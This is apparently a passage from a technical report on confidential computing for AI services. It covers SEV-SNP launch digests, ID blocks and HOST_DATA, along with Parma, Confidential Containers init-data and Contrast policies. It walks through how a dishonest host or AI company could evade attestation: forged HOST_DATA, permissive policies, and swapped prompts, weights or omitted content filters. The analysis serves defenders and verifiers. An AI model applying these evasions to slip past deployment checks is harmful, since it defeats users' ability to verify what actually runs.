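With an ID block, the AMD Secure Processor can stop the launch of a guest with the wrong digest, instead of leaving a verifier to reject its report later. The guest's owner calculates the expected digest in advance and signs a 96-byte structure that contains:

- the expected launch digest;
- the expected guest policy;
- two 16-byte identifiers, which the owner may use to name the image and the family it belongs to;
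- the version of the ID block's format;
- a security version number for the guest.

The owner gives the host the ID block, the signature and the public key. During SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH, the AMD Secure Processor compares the expected digest and policy with the actual ones and checks the signature. If any check fails, the command returns an error and the guest never runs.

The host decides whether to supply an ID block, so a malicious host can leave it out or sign a different block with its own key. A verifier detects this by checking the report, which contains a SHA-384 hash of the public key that signed the ID block. If the hash matches that of the owner's key, the owner approved this digest and policy.

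This lets verifiers accept a key instead of a list of digests. Asad and colleagues point out that verifiers then need to track only the authorised signers, however many images those signers approve. Verifiers can also reject outdated releases by requiring a minimum security version number, as with the version number in the manifest.

For an AI service, the value of this shortcut depends on who holds the key. If the company holds it, users who check the key can tell that the company approved the launch, which is useful if they worry mainly about the cloud provider. But the company can also sign the digest of a guest with a different model or prompt, and users who check only the key won't notice. To check the company, users have to compare the digest with one that matches a manifest they know, or rely on an auditor who holds the key and signs only after inspecting the release.

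Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for confidential containers, uses the ID block differently, so that the AMD Secure Processor checks the digest without customers having to trust the company with a signing key. Contrast starts with a fixed signature, the pair (2, 1), and calculates a public key that makes it valid for the given ID block, whereas a signer would normally choose a private key and use it to produce the signature. Nobody knows the private key that matches this public key, so nobody can use it to sign a different block. The public key's hash in the report then depends only on the contents of the ID block, chiefly the expected digest and policy.

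### Why a fleet has many valid digests

A company that runs the same manifest on many servers may see different digests, because the digest also depends on details of the virtual machine.

The virtual firmware's pages are part of the initial memory, so any new build of OVMF changes the digest, even if the update has nothing to do with the model. Aleksander's guide says customers will get at least three days' notice by email before the provider updates the firmware, so that they can update the digest they expect.

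The number of virtual CPUs affects the launch measurement because each virtual CPU has its own page of initial state. VPSBG, another hosting provider, warns that two otherwise identical guests with different numbers of virtual CPUs will have different measurements.

The launch digest also depends on the CPU model. QEMU puts a number identifying the CPU model in one of the registers in the initial CPU state, according to the instructions for VirTEE's *sev-snp-measure*, an open-source tool for predicting digests. For the model QEMU calls EPYC-v4, this number is 0x800f12.

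The same page of CPU state has a field that records which protection features are on. Before version 6.6, the Linux kernel supported only the basic SEV-SNP feature for guests, and the field's value was 0x1. Later versions turn on a second feature by default, which makes the value 0x21. Upgrading the host's kernel can therefore change the digest even if the guest's software stays the same.

Suppose the company offers guests with 8, 16 or 32 virtual CPUs, uses two CPU models, and is replacing one firmware build with another. It then has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 valid digests for one manifest. While it is also replacing that manifest with a new version, it has 24. If some hosts have an older kernel that sets the feature field differently, the number can reach 48.

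The company can shorten the list by giving all its guests the same virtual CPU model and the same number of CPUs, where the hardware allows it. IGVM files make each configuration explicit, but the company still needs a separate file for each CPU count.

Version 5 of the attestation report and later changes to AMD's own firmware don't add to this list. PAGE_INFO doesn't include the AMD Secure Processor's firmware version, so updating that firmware doesn't change the digest.

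### Predicting a digest

Every input to the digest is either public or under the operator's control, so a verifier can calculate the expected value without launching a guest. With sev-snp-measure, the command for the example might look like this:

```
sev-snp-measure --mode snp --vcpus 16 --vcpu-type EPYC-v4 \
  --guest-features 0x21 \
  --ovmf firmware.fd --kernel kernel.bin --initrd startup.img \
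  --append "console=ttyS0 manifest_sha256=5e0c…d2"
```

The tool performs the same calculation as the AMD Secure Processor. It starts with the firmware pages, adds the table of hashes, and ends with the initial state of each virtual CPU. The result is a 48-byte value to compare with MEASUREMENT.

Because each step needs only the digest from the step before, the tool can save the digest once the firmware has been measured and reuse it. A verifier with 12 configurations and two firmware builds can do the firmware calculation twice, then do the remaining steps for each configuration. The package also includes a program that creates a signed ID block from the predicted digest.

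Aleksander demonstrates the whole process on one machine, first running the tool on the 77 MB image and the provider's published firmware to predict MEASUREMENT for a guest with one virtual CPU of the EPYC-Milan type. Aleksander then requests a report from inside the running guest, and all 48 bytes of MEASUREMENT match the prediction. The guide advises customers to make the prediction on a machine they trust, separate from the guest they are checking.

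This works for anyone who has the exact files, but it doesn't show what the files do. A verifier who has read the startup program's source code still needs to know that the program in the ramdisk was built from it. With a reproducible build, the same source and tools produce the same bytes, so the verifier can build the ramdisk, run sev-snp-measure on it and compare the result with the launch digest in the report, without relying on the company's copy.

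Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible. Asad and colleagues list three common causes: a compiler whose output varies, a dependency without a fixed version, and a timestamp inside the finished file. Each of these changes the digest even if the program behaves the same way. To address part of the problem, Aleksander's guide sets the option reproducible="yes" in dracut, the program that builds the image, so that dracut leaves out details that vary between builds. The verifier also needs the same versions of the kernel, the system libraries and dracut.

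The firmware needs the same treatment, since it checks the other files. Aleksander's provider takes its OVMF file from an official Debian package and publishes the file's hash, so customers can check it against Debian's copy. VPSBG publishes instructions for rebuilding its firmware. If a company publishes only finished files, outsiders can predict the digest but must either trust the company about which source code produced the files or examine the machine code.

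## How can HOST_DATA bind a manifest when an untrusted host fills it in?

If the launch image contains the manifest's hash, every new manifest requires a new set of launch digests. The company can avoid this by keeping one image and having the host put the hash in HOST_DATA instead. A dishonest host can write a different value, but it can write to the field only once, every report shows what it wrote, and measured code inside the guest can reject a manifest that doesn't match.

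### From the launch command to the report

The host supplies HOST_DATA as a parameter of SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH, the last of the three launch commands. According to AMD's specification, the firmware copies the value into the guest context, a page of memory that also holds the guest's keys, policy and launch digest. The firmware encrypts this page, and the hypervisor can't write to it.

The firmware accepts SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH only while a guest is launching. The command puts the guest in the running state, and no command returns it to the launching state. A host that wants a different HOST_DATA therefore has to launch a new guest, with new keys and none of the old guest's memory.

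The launch digest doesn't cover HOST_DATA, which the host supplies after the AMD Secure Processor has measured the last page. Two guests with the same image and different manifests therefore have the same MEASUREMENT.

The ID block leaves HOST_DATA out as well. The owner signs it to approve a digest and a guest policy, but the AMD Secure Processor will start that guest with any HOST_DATA. An owner who wants to sign the manifest's hash too could put it in the ID block's two 16-byte identifiers, which together are the right length. The firmware doesn't interpret these identifiers either, and they appear in the report.

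If the cloud provider moves a running guest to another machine, HOST_DATA moves with the rest of the guest context, so reports from the new machine show the same value. A migration agent, which is a confidential VM, can handle the move. It receives the context from one AMD Secure Processor and passes it to another, and the checks that AMD lists for the receiving side wouldn't detect a change to HOST_DATA. AMD therefore counts the agent among the things a verifier has to trust. The guest's report identifies the agent, and the verifier should either check the agent's own report or reject guests that have a migration agent.

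HOST_DATA also affects the guest's keys. A guest can request a key that the AMD Secure Processor derives from a secret in the chip, for instance to encrypt a disk it will reuse after a restart. The firmware always mixes HOST_DATA into this key, so a guest launched with version 8 of the manifest can't derive the key that version 7 used. The firmware includes the launch digest only if the guest requests it. Otherwise, the host could launch a malicious image with the same HOST_DATA and derive the same key, unless the original launch used an ID block, because the firmware also mixes in the owner's signing key.

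### Setting the field with QEMU

On a Linux host, QEMU hands HOST_DATA to KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines, and KVM hands it to the AMD Secure Processor. QEMU has had an option for this since version 9.1. For a manifest with the hash 5e0c…d2, the option might look like this:

```
-object sev-snp-guest,id=sev0,kernel-hashes=on,host-data=Xg…I=
```

The value is the same hash in base64. QEMU reports an error if the value doesn't decode to exactly 32 bytes. If the operator leaves the option out, HOST_DATA contains 32 zero bytes, so a verifier should treat all zeros as no commitment.

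A fault anywhere in this chain would show up in the reports. Lendacky (2022), reviewing a draft of KVM's launch code on the Linux kernel mailing list, noticed that it accepted the 32 bytes but never copied them into the firmware command. Guests launched with that draft would have had zeros in the HOST_DATA field of every report, and a verifier expecting a hash would have rejected them.

### Three ways for the host to cheat

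Let h be the hash of version 7 of the example manifest. The startup program now takes h from HOST_DATA instead of the kernel command line. It reads the field from an attestation report that it requests from the AMD Secure Processor. The processor encrypts its reply, so the host can't substitute a forged one. The program then hashes the manifest the host delivered and stops if the result differs from h.

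The verifier knows h, and also knows the launch digest D of the image that contains this program. If the host wants to run a different manifest, it has three options:

| What the host does | What happens in the guest | MEASUREMENT | HOST_DATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers another manifest and writes that manifest's hash | The check passes and the server starts | D | Not h |
| Delivers another manifest but writes h | The check fails and the startup program stops | D | h |
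| Delivers another manifest, writes h and boots an image that skips the check | The server starts | Not D | h |

With the first option, the guest works normally and runs the wrong manifest, but the verifier sees an unexpected value in HOST_DATA and rejects the report.

With the second, both fields have the expected values, but the server never starts. The host can still request a report about the stalled guest, but that report's REPORT_DATA is all zeros, so the host can't use it to vouch for another machine.

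With the third, the host has a working server and the right HOST_DATA, so the verifier can catch it only by checking MEASUREMENT. The company publishes h, so anyone with a suitable AMD server can write it into the HOST_DATA of a guest running any software and get a genuine signed report. The verifier therefore can't rely on HOST_DATA until it has matched MEASUREMENT with an image whose code compares the manifest with the field. Checking MEASUREMENT alone isn't enough either, because D is the same for every manifest.

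If both fields match and REPORT_DATA ties the report to the user's connection, then the startup program ran and accepted a manifest whose SHA-256 hash is h. Nobody can find a second manifest with that hash, so the program accepted version 7, whether or not the host is honest.

### Parma's execution policies

*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. Parma is the design behind the confidential version of Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft cloud service for running containers.

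In Parma, each group of containers runs in its own confidential VM, called the utility VM. A program inside it, the guest agent, mounts disks and starts containers on commands from the provider's software on the host. The provider needs this control to automate the service, but the launch digest covers only the utility VM's operating system and the agent. A malicious host could start the expected containers, wait until a key server checked the report and released the customer's decryption key, and then command the agent to start another container that stole the data. Requesting a new report with fresh REPORT_DATA wouldn't help, because the host could start that container just after the key server checked the new report.

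The provider's control software could instead run inside the confidential VM, where the containers' owner would control it. Johnson and colleagues reject this option because the owner's customers would then have to trust the owner. In their example, a bank's customers would have to trust that the bank had run, and would keep running, only the expected commands. Users of an AI service would likewise have to trust the company that runs the model.

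Parma instead has the customer write an execution policy before launch. This is a set of rules about what the agent may do, written in a policy language called Rego. The launch then goes as follows:

1. The customer writes the policy and computes its hash.
2. The host launches the utility VM with that hash in HOST_DATA.
3. The host sends the policy itself to the agent.
4. The agent hashes the policy and compares the result with HOST_DATA.
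5. From then on, the agent consults the policy before it carries out any request from the host.

Microsoft's 2022 code change *Add guest package for fetching attestation report via syscall* introduced step 4. The agent fetches an attestation report, reads HOST_DATA from it and checks the value against the hash of the policy it received.

The paper suggests hashing the policy with SHA-512, but a SHA-512 hash is 64 bytes and wouldn't fit in HOST_DATA. The implementation uses SHA-256, according to Microsoft's documentation for *package securitypolicy*. The software receives the policy as base64 text and decodes it before hashing. A verifier who hashes the base64 text directly will get a different value and reject an honest guest.

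Johnson and colleagues list 17 kinds of action that need the policy's approval. Each has an enforcement point, a rule that allows or denies it. The main ones are:

| Request from the host | What the policy can check |
|---|---|
| Mount a disk with part of a container's files | The disk's dm-verity root hash and the mount location |
| Combine several disks into a container's file system | Which disks, and in what order |
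| Create a container | The command, environment variables, working directory and mounts |
| Run another program in a container or in the utility VM | The command, environment variables and working directory |
| Mount a writable disk | The mount location and whether the disk uses encryption |
| Stop a container or send a signal to a program | Which container or program, and which signal |
| Read logs, stack dumps or properties | Whether to allow it at all |

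The order of the disks matters because a file on a later disk replaces a file of the same name on an earlier one. The last row is included because logs and stack dumps can contain users' data. Rules can also record what has happened. In the paper's sample rule, the policy records where the agent has mounted a disk, then blocks the host from mounting a second disk in the same place.

Most of the example manifest could go into such a policy. The root hashes would identify the server's files and, if the company packaged them the same way, the weights, tokenizer and template. The command would fix the launch settings. The system prompt could be a file on one of the disks.

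### Does the policy cover everything that follows?

Johnson and colleagues argue that, with an execution policy, a verifier can also use a report about the launch to draw conclusions about what happens afterward. They use induction, arguing that the containers and their data are safe from the host at the start and that no later step can change this.

At the start, MEASUREMENT and HOST_DATA confirm that the utility VM and the policy are the ones the verifier expects. Every action after that must pass an enforcement point. The host could have altered that enforcement point only before launch, and doing so would have changed one of the two fields. So if every action the policy allows keeps the data safe, no sequence of allowed actions can expose it.

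The argument depends on that last condition, which the paper doesn't prove. Johnson and colleagues say they designed their enforcement points carefully to preserve the property, and that end users must decide whether to accept the utility VM and the policy. The induction is valid, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the policy and the code that enforces it.

A policy can be too permissive. Microsoft's code has a setting called allow_all, which the developers used to run the system with every check in place but always passing. A guest with such a policy still has a well-formed hash in HOST_DATA, and the agent still finds that the policy matches it. The verifier therefore has to read the policy itself or rely on someone who has.

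Small gaps in the policy are harder to notice. For each environment variable, the policy can require an exact value or allow any value that matches a pattern. If the server reads its system prompt from a variable called SYSTEM_PROMPT, and the policy allows any text there, the host can start the container with any prompt without changing HOST_DATA.

The agent may also contain bugs. The induction assumes that the agent finishes each action before starting the next. If it handled two requests at once, the host might be able to change a container's disks after the agent had checked them and before the container started. The policy and both fields of the report would be correct, but the container would have the wrong files.

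Other changes never reach the agent. If the server has an administrative interface that accepts a new prompt over the network, the request goes straight to the container, so none of the 17 enforcement points applies. The policy can fix which server program runs, but the verifier must still find out what changes that program allows.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the host can also return old data from a writable disk. Parma encrypts the disk and attaches a check value to each block, but an old block with its old check value still passes. If a company overwrites the weights on such a disk with a new version under the same key, the host could return some of the old blocks without the guest noticing. A read-only disk with dm-verity doesn't have this problem.

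### What the policy cost in 2023

Johnson and colleagues measured Parma on a server with a 32-core EPYC 7543P processor and 128 GB of memory. They ran each workload in an ordinary container, in one under SEV-SNP, and in one under SEV-SNP with an execution policy.

SEV-SNP reduced the average score by 13.1% on the integer programs of SPEC2017, a standard set of processor benchmarks, and the policy brought the total reduction to 13.4%. Reductions for individual programs ranged from 1% to 38%. The database Redis lost 18% of its speed to SEV-SNP and a further 1% to the policy. For Nvidia's Triton, a server for running AI models, the figures were 26% and 1%. The researchers attribute most of the slowdown to the extra checks SEV-SNP makes when a program looks up an address in memory.

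The policy's low overhead makes sense because the agent checks the policy when the host makes a request, not when a container answers a user. The 26% figure for Triton is a weaker guide to today's services, because the processor is two generations behind AMD's EPYC 9005 series and the paper mentions no GPU in the test machine, while large language models normally do most of their work on GPUs.

### One image for many manifests

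HOST_DATA saves the most work when a company has many manifests. The company in the earlier example had 12 valid launch digests for each manifest. Suppose it gives each of 100 business customers a separate system prompt, and so a separate manifest. If the manifest's hash is part of the launch image, there are 12 × 100 = 1,200 valid digests. With HOST_DATA, there are 12 digests and 100 hashes, or 112 values, and each customer needs only the 12 digests and its own hash.

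Changing the prompt also doesn't change the launch image, so nobody has to calculate new digests or sign new ID blocks. Azure's containers work this way. Microsoft's documentation for CCF, a framework for running services that several organisations govern together, has separate procedures for approving a HOST_DATA value and for approving the signer of the utility VM's measurement. When the members of a service update a container image, they approve a new HOST_DATA value and can leave the other approval as it is. Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, divides the fields in the same way, with the policy's hash in HOST_DATA and the kernel, ramdisk and command line under MEASUREMENT.

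If the manifest is in the launch image, one value covers everything. A verifier who compares MEASUREMENT with the right digest necessarily checks the manifest too, and an ID block that specifies that digest also fixes the manifest. If the manifest is bound through HOST_DATA instead, a verifier who checks only MEASUREMENT will accept any manifest the host supplies.

Keeping two separate lists creates another risk, because a host can combine any digest on one list with any hash on the other. For example, if version 8 of the manifest adds an entry for a content filter, and the startup program in the old image ignores entries it doesn't recognise, a host could launch the old image with the new manifest. Both values would be on the verifier's lists, but the filter wouldn't run. The verifier can prevent this by removing old digests promptly or by approving digests and hashes in pairs.

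HOST_DATA also holds only one hash. If a container platform already uses it for an execution policy, the company must put its manifest, or the manifest's hash, inside that policy. Updates take extra work with either method. Johnson and colleagues point out that when a customer fixes a security flaw in a container, the policy's hash changes, and the customer must update every key server that checks for the old one.

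### What the large clouds let a tenant set

A company that runs QEMU on its own servers can set HOST_DATA as it likes. A tenant on a public cloud depends on what the provider offers. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared the confidential computing services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google as they stood in early 2025. For SEV-SNP, they found the following:

| Service | What the tenant can commit to before launch | Can outsiders reproduce the launch measurement? | Can the guest request reports from the hardware? |
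|---|---|---|---|
| Azure confidential VMs | Nothing | No | No |
| Azure confidential containers | An execution policy, through HOST_DATA | No | Yes |
| Amazon Web Services | Nothing | Yes, but it covers only the firmware | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Nothing | No | Yes |

On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the tenant can't supply identity data before launch, so it can't put a manifest's hash in HOST_DATA. Amazon also doesn't accept an ID block or custom firmware. Amazon's firmware is open source, so a verifier can rebuild it and reproduce the digest in MEASUREMENT. But that digest doesn't cover the operating system, including the kernel and its command line, so the tenant can't use the launch-image method either.

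On Azure's confidential VMs, a layer of Microsoft software runs between the guest and the hardware. This layer requests a single report while the guest is loading and stores it, so the guest can't put its own data in REPORT_DATA. Instead, the layer links the report to a virtual TPM. The tenant has to trust this layer because its source code isn't public.

Azure's confidential containers were the only service in the comparison to put a tenant's own commitment in HOST_DATA. Microsoft publishes the code that enforces the policy, but Eisoldt and colleagues found that outsiders couldn't build the whole utility VM from source and reproduce its measurement. Instead, Microsoft signs a statement of the correct measurement, and the verifier has to trust Microsoft that the utility VM enforces the policy.

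Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that this defeats the purpose of confidential computing, which is supposed to work without trust in the cloud provider. That's a fair objection for a tenant who wants to keep data from Microsoft, but it has less force for users who want to check an AI company that rents these containers. These users can compare the policy's hash with HOST_DATA, and the AI company can't alter the utility VM that enforces the policy. The users still have to trust Microsoft to have built the utility VM correctly and not to help the AI company deceive them.

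## How do confidential containers use HOST_DATA to carry init-data?

Parma puts the hash of a policy in HOST_DATA. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in confidential VMs, uses the field for the hash of a larger document called init-data. This document can hold a policy, the address of a key server and other settings, so an AI company can also put the hashes of its weights and prompt in it.

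### One guest image for many pods

The project builds on Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines. It starts containers in groups called pods, and its control plane decides which machine runs each pod. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers (CoCo) infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) explains that Confidential Containers treats the control plane as untrusted, so the guest can't accept the pod description it sends without checking it.

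Another open-source project, Kata Containers, gives each pod its own virtual machine. The Kata runtime on the host launches the virtual machine, and the Kata agent inside it starts the containers when the runtime sends a request. According to Red Hat (2026), whose OpenShift product includes Confidential Containers, the virtual machine is a confidential VM on servers with SEV-SNP or similar hardware. A separate service, Trustee, checks attestation reports and releases keys and other secrets to guests whose reports pass.

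Every pod can start from the same guest image, which contains the kernel, the agent and the attestation software. Kulke's *Policing a Sandbox* points out that the image's measurement then stays the same whatever the pod runs. The policy and the key server's address differ from pod to pod, so they can't go in the shared image.

The image's measurement also gives little information about what the pod will do. To start a pod with one web server, the runtime sends the agent a series of requests to create a sandbox, copy files into it, and create and start two containers. Kubernetes adds some environment variables, and other software in the control plane may rewrite the pod's description before launch. Kulke considers recording every request in a runtime measurement register, but not all hardware has one, and the requests' contents depend on the cluster and are hard to predict. The project instead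 uses a policy that limits which requests the agent will accept.

No software in the guest can write to HOST_DATA, so an attacker who takes over a model server and breaks out of its container can't overwrite a hash stored there. If the guest instead hashed its own policy at startup and kept the hash in memory to add to later evidence, the attacker could overwrite it and make a permissive policy look like a strict one. Kulke rejects that design because processes sometimes escape from their containers.

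### The init-data document

The project's *Initdata Specification* gives the document three fields:

- version, the version of the format, currently 0.1.0;
- algorithm, the hash function, typically SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512;
- data, a set of named texts, usually the contents of configuration files.

For the example company, the document might look like this:

```toml
version = "0.1.0"
algorithm = "sha256"

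[data]
"aa.toml" = '''
[token_configs.kbs]
url = "<address of Trustee>"
'''

"policy.rego" = '''
package agent_policy

import future.keywords.every
import future.keywords.if
import future.keywords.in

default CreateSandboxRequest := true
default StartContainerRequest := true
default CreateContainerRequest := false
default ExecProcessRequest := false
default SetPolicyRequest := false

allowed_images := {
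  "pause",
  "example/model-server@sha256:b7d0…e8",
}

CreateContainerRequest if {
  every storage in input.storages {
    storage.source in allowed_images
  }
}
'''

"manifest.json" = '''
<the example manifest, with its hashes>
'''
```

This is TOML, a text format for settings in which three quotation marks can enclose a whole file. The specification also allows JSON, but JSON needs an escape character for every quotation mark and line break inside a file.

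The attestation agent, a guest program that sends evidence, gets Trustee's location from the aa.toml entry. The policy lets the Kata agent create containers only from the company's server image or from "pause", a placeholder container that Kubernetes adds to each pod. A working policy would also allow several other routine requests.

The specification allows any entry under data, but Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes only three that the standard guest software uses: aa.toml, policy.rego and cdh.toml, which configures image and secret downloads. The company would therefore have to either add a guest program that reads and enforces manifest.json, or put the manifest's hash in the command that starts the server and write a policy that accepts only that command.

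### From the pod's description to the agent

The document reaches the agent as follows:

1. The company compresses the file with gzip, converts it to base64 text and adds it to the pod's description as an annotation (a labelled note) called io.katacontainers.config.hypervisor.cc_init_data.
2. Kubernetes chooses a machine and sends the description to the Kata runtime there.
3. The runtime decodes the annotation, hashes the TOML file and launches the guest with the hash in HOST_DATA. It also passes the file into the guest.
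4. Software in the guest hashes the file and compares the result with HOST_DATA. If they differ, the pod fails to start.
5. The guest software applies the settings, and the Kata agent starts enforcing the policy.
6. When the pod needs a secret, the attestation agent sends evidence to Trustee. Trustee checks the init-data's hash against the hardware report, and can also apply rules about the document's contents before it releases anything.

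The init-data is compressed because Kubernetes limits the size of annotations, and Kulke notes that policies for complex pods can exceed the limit. Compression doesn't affect the hash, which covers the decompressed file.

If a hostile control plane edits the annotation, HOST_DATA changes with it. The guest's own check then passes, and only a verifier who knows the expected hash will notice the change. In the setup CNCF describes, the annotation is added automatically by a tool called Kyverno, which runs in the untrusted control plane. This is safe because the company's security team writes the init-data and runs the service that verifies it.

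That arrangement protects a company from its cloud provider. Users who want to check the company can't rely on a Trustee that the company runs. They need the attestation report and the init-data document so they can compare the two themselves.

They also need to know that the guest contains the check in step 4, which they can establish only from MEASUREMENT. Red Hat's product didn't fully support this in 2026. The Red Hat issue *Test reference TEE measurements for the initrd to do remote attestation* notes that the build process didn't compute or publish the expected hash of the initial ramdisk. Red Hat's overview from June lists integrity protection for the virtual machine's image as a future improvement. A customer can compute the ramdisk's hash independently. But if the guest runs its agent from an unprotected image, the host could remove the check and still write the expected init-data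 hash in HOST_DATA.

### What the agent policy allows

Like Parma's guest agent, the Kata agent checks each request from the host against its policy, as *How to use the Kata Agent Policy* explains. For a model server, these requests matter most:

| Request | What the host could do if the policy always allowed it |
|---|---|
| CreateContainerRequest | Start any program, including a server with another model |
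| ExecProcessRequest | Run commands inside the server's container |
| CopyFileRequest | Put its own files into the guest |
| SetPolicyRequest | Replace the policy while HOST_DATA still shows the old hash |

Kulke tested a policy that allowed the command whoami in a web server's container. The guest ran whoami but rejected ls, which lists files, and returned a message that the policy had blocked it.

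Some published example policies allow much more than a verifier might expect. The sample policy in Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, part of the guide to version 1.12, denies ExecProcessRequest and SetPolicyRequest but allows every CreateContainerRequest and CopyFileRequest. Red Hat tells customers to disable ExecProcessRequest at a minimum, because otherwise a cluster administrator could open a shell in the container and read its data. That is sensible for privacy, but a report with this policy's hash doesn't show which server is running. The guide's optional image signature check would limit the host to images that the company had signed, but users still wouldn't know which of those images the host had started.

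Whether a policy uses "every" or "some" also changes what it allows. The example above uses "every", as Kulke's policy does, so each item the host wants to mount must be on the list. The sample policy from Confidential Containers uses "some", which requires only one match, so a request that combined the approved image with an extra volume from the host would satisfy it.

Kata Containers includes a tool called genpolicy that writes a policy from a pod's description. Confidential Containers recommends it for complex pods and advises users to review the result.

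### Fitting the digest into the field

As with the manifest, the hash covers the document's exact bytes, so JSON and TOML versions of the same settings have different hashes.

Other confidential computing hardware has fields similar to HOST_DATA, with different sizes. The *Initdata Specification* says to cut bytes from the end of a digest that is too long, and to add zero bytes to the end of one that is too short. For a SHA-384 digest, which has 48 bytes, this gives:

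| Hardware | Field | Size in bytes | What the field holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | HOST_DATA | 32 | The first 32 bytes of the digest |
| Intel TDX | MRCONFIGID | 48 | The whole digest |
| Arm CCA | CCA_REALM_PERSONALIZATION_VALUE | 64 | The digest and 16 zero bytes |
| Intel SGX | CONFIGID | 64 | The digest and 16 zero bytes |
| IBM Secure Execution | user_data | 256 | The digest and 208 zero bytes |

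When the evidence comes from a virtual TPM, the attestation agent adds the init-data hash after launch to PCR 8, one of the TPM's extendable registers. Cohere's *Verifying deployment* describes evidence from a virtual TPM for AI models on Azure.

Red Hat's *initdata handling for bare metal*, a bug report also known as KATA-4398, includes a real SHA-384 digest from an Intel TDX guest. Here it is in groups of four bytes:

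```
889abf47 18f037e3 8d74464c 11e7c91a 6e9890b5 546409e1 e7df9de7 a51ca931
52bf847b d2440328 e90adb18 b150ed67
```

TDX has room for both lines. If the same document went to an SEV-SNP guest, HOST_DATA would contain only the first line.

Cutting the SHA-384 digest to its first 256 bits weakens it, but not enough to matter in practice. Finding two documents with the same n-bit hash takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, which is 2¹⁹² for the full digest and 2¹²⁸ for the shortened one. 2¹²⁸ attempts, the same number as for SHA-256, is far beyond any computer. This is the relevant measure for checking an AI company, because a dishonest company could write both documents, publish the harmless one and run the other. Matching a document that someone else had already written would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Padding adds no security, so finding two documents with the same SHA-256 digest in the TDX field still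 takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Truncation does make it easy to calculate the wrong reference value (the value a verifier expects to find). Suppose the document specifies SHA-384 and the guest runs on SEV-SNP. Someone following mixed instructions could arrive at any of these values:

| Calculation | Does it match HOST_DATA? |
|---|---|
| The first 32 bytes of SHA-384(document) | Yes |
| All 48 bytes of SHA-384(document) | No, it is too long |
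| SHA-256(document) | No, it is an unrelated value |
| SHA-256(32 zero bytes ‖ SHA-384(document)) | No, it is the value for a TPM register |

Issue KATA-4398 reported a mix-up of this kind in Red Hat's instructions for running confidential containers directly on physical servers. The instructions used both SHA-384 and SHA-256 and referred to TPM registers that don't exist in that setup, so the check on init-data failed. Red Hat has marked the issue as resolved, but in its guide to version 1.12 it still tells readers to combine the document's hash with 32 zero bytes and record the result as PCR8_HASH.

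A wrong reference value makes the verifier reject legitimate guests, which is safer than accepting illegitimate ones. But an operator whose pods keep failing may turn the check off. Red Hat's version of Trustee has a permissive profile, meant for development, that allows all requests for secrets.

On SEV-SNP, an operator can avoid truncation by choosing SHA-256, whose digest exactly fills HOST_DATA. A Go package for generating init-data uses SHA-256 by default (pkg.go.dev, *initdata*, 2026). The sample document from Confidential Containers specifies SHA-384, which suits the TDX pod in the same example but not an SEV-SNP pod.

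### Contrast, from policy to certificate

Edgeless Systems' Contrast uses init-data to decide which pods may join a deployment. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* sets out the procedure, which for a model server would run as follows:

1. The company runs Contrast's command-line tool on the files that describe its pods to Kubernetes. For each container, the tool records the image's hash and works out which arguments and environment variables to permit. It writes these into a policy, puts the policy in an init-data document and attaches the document to the pod.
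2. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a machine. The Kata runtime launches the guest with the document's SHA-256 hash in HOST_DATA.
3. A program in the guest, the initdata-processor, compares the document with HOST_DATA. If they match, it saves the policy in encrypted memory for the Kata agent.
4. The company sends a list of permitted init-data documents to the Coordinator, a Contrast service that runs in a confidential VM of its own.
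5. Another program in the guest, the Initializer, sends the Coordinator an attestation report and asks for a certificate. REPORT_DATA ties the report to the guest's public key and to a fresh random number.
6. The Coordinator checks that the hash in HOST_DATA is on its list, and issues the certificate.

The certificate lets the pod communicate with the rest of the deployment. If the company runs fifty model servers, a user can verify the Coordinator and its list once instead of checking fifty reports, because the Coordinator has already checked each server's report.

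The user still has to find out what the documents on the list permit. Edgeless Systems warns that policies must be generated in an environment the workload's owner trusts, since anyone who can alter the files at that stage can compromise the whole deployment. An AI company generates its own policies, so its users need to read them or have an auditor do so. The rules are the same in every Contrast policy and only the data section varies, so an auditor can study the rules once, then read only the data for each new release.

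With a correct policy, the host can start a container only from the image that the tool recorded, with the specified command and arguments. It can't add unexpected environment variables, run other programs in the container or send data to its standard input. In the example manifest, the policy covers the server_image entry. It also covers the launch entry if the server takes its settings only from its command.

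Edgeless Systems also lists three things the policy doesn't check. In each case, the host could make a change without affecting MEASUREMENT or HOST_DATA:

| What the policy doesn't check | What could happen to an AI service |
|---|---|
| Whether every container starts, and in what order | The host leaves out a content filter that runs in its own container |
| Whether all the expected environment variables are present | The host omits a variable that turns on a safety setting, and the server uses its default |
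| The contents of volumes, apart from a container's root volume | The host supplies different weights or a different prompt |

Edgeless Systems' *Planned features and limitations*, which covers an earlier version of Contrast, explains that Contrast's policies keep no record of previous requests, so they can't enforce the order of requests. Parma's policies can keep such a record. The company can handle missing containers and variables by writing the server's code so that it won't start without its settings and won't answer if it can't reach the filter.

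### Weights and prompts on mounted volumes

A volume is storage that Kubernetes attaches to a container separately from its image. A system prompt might well be stored on one as a ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object for settings. The company can then edit the prompt without rebuilding the server's image.

Contrast's policy doesn't check the text of a prompt that Kubernetes mounts from a ConfigMap as a file. The host can therefore change the prompt, and the change won't show up in any attestation report. If Kubernetes instead passes the prompt as an environment variable, Contrast's tool takes its value into account when writing the policy.

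NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes three options for the weights. The company can include the weights in the container image as encrypted files, mount them from encrypted storage, or have the guest download them after it starts.

The policy fixes the image's hash, which covers any weights in the image. But Confidential Containers downloads images inside the guest and keeps them in memory, according to Red Hat, and a guest has only 2 GB by default. The example model's image alone would need at least 140 GB of guest memory.

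An encrypted volume avoids that drawback and prevents the host from reading the weights, but it doesn't identify them. The company holds the key, so it can put a different model on the volume without changing HOST_DATA. It can also swap a downloaded model without changing HOST_DATA, unless the guest checks what it receives.

Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* closes this gap with dm-verity, and a Contrast user could do the same. The company would put weights_root in the server's start command, and a startup program in the server's image would pass it to dm-verity. Contrast supports persistent volumes only as raw block devices, which dm-verity works on.

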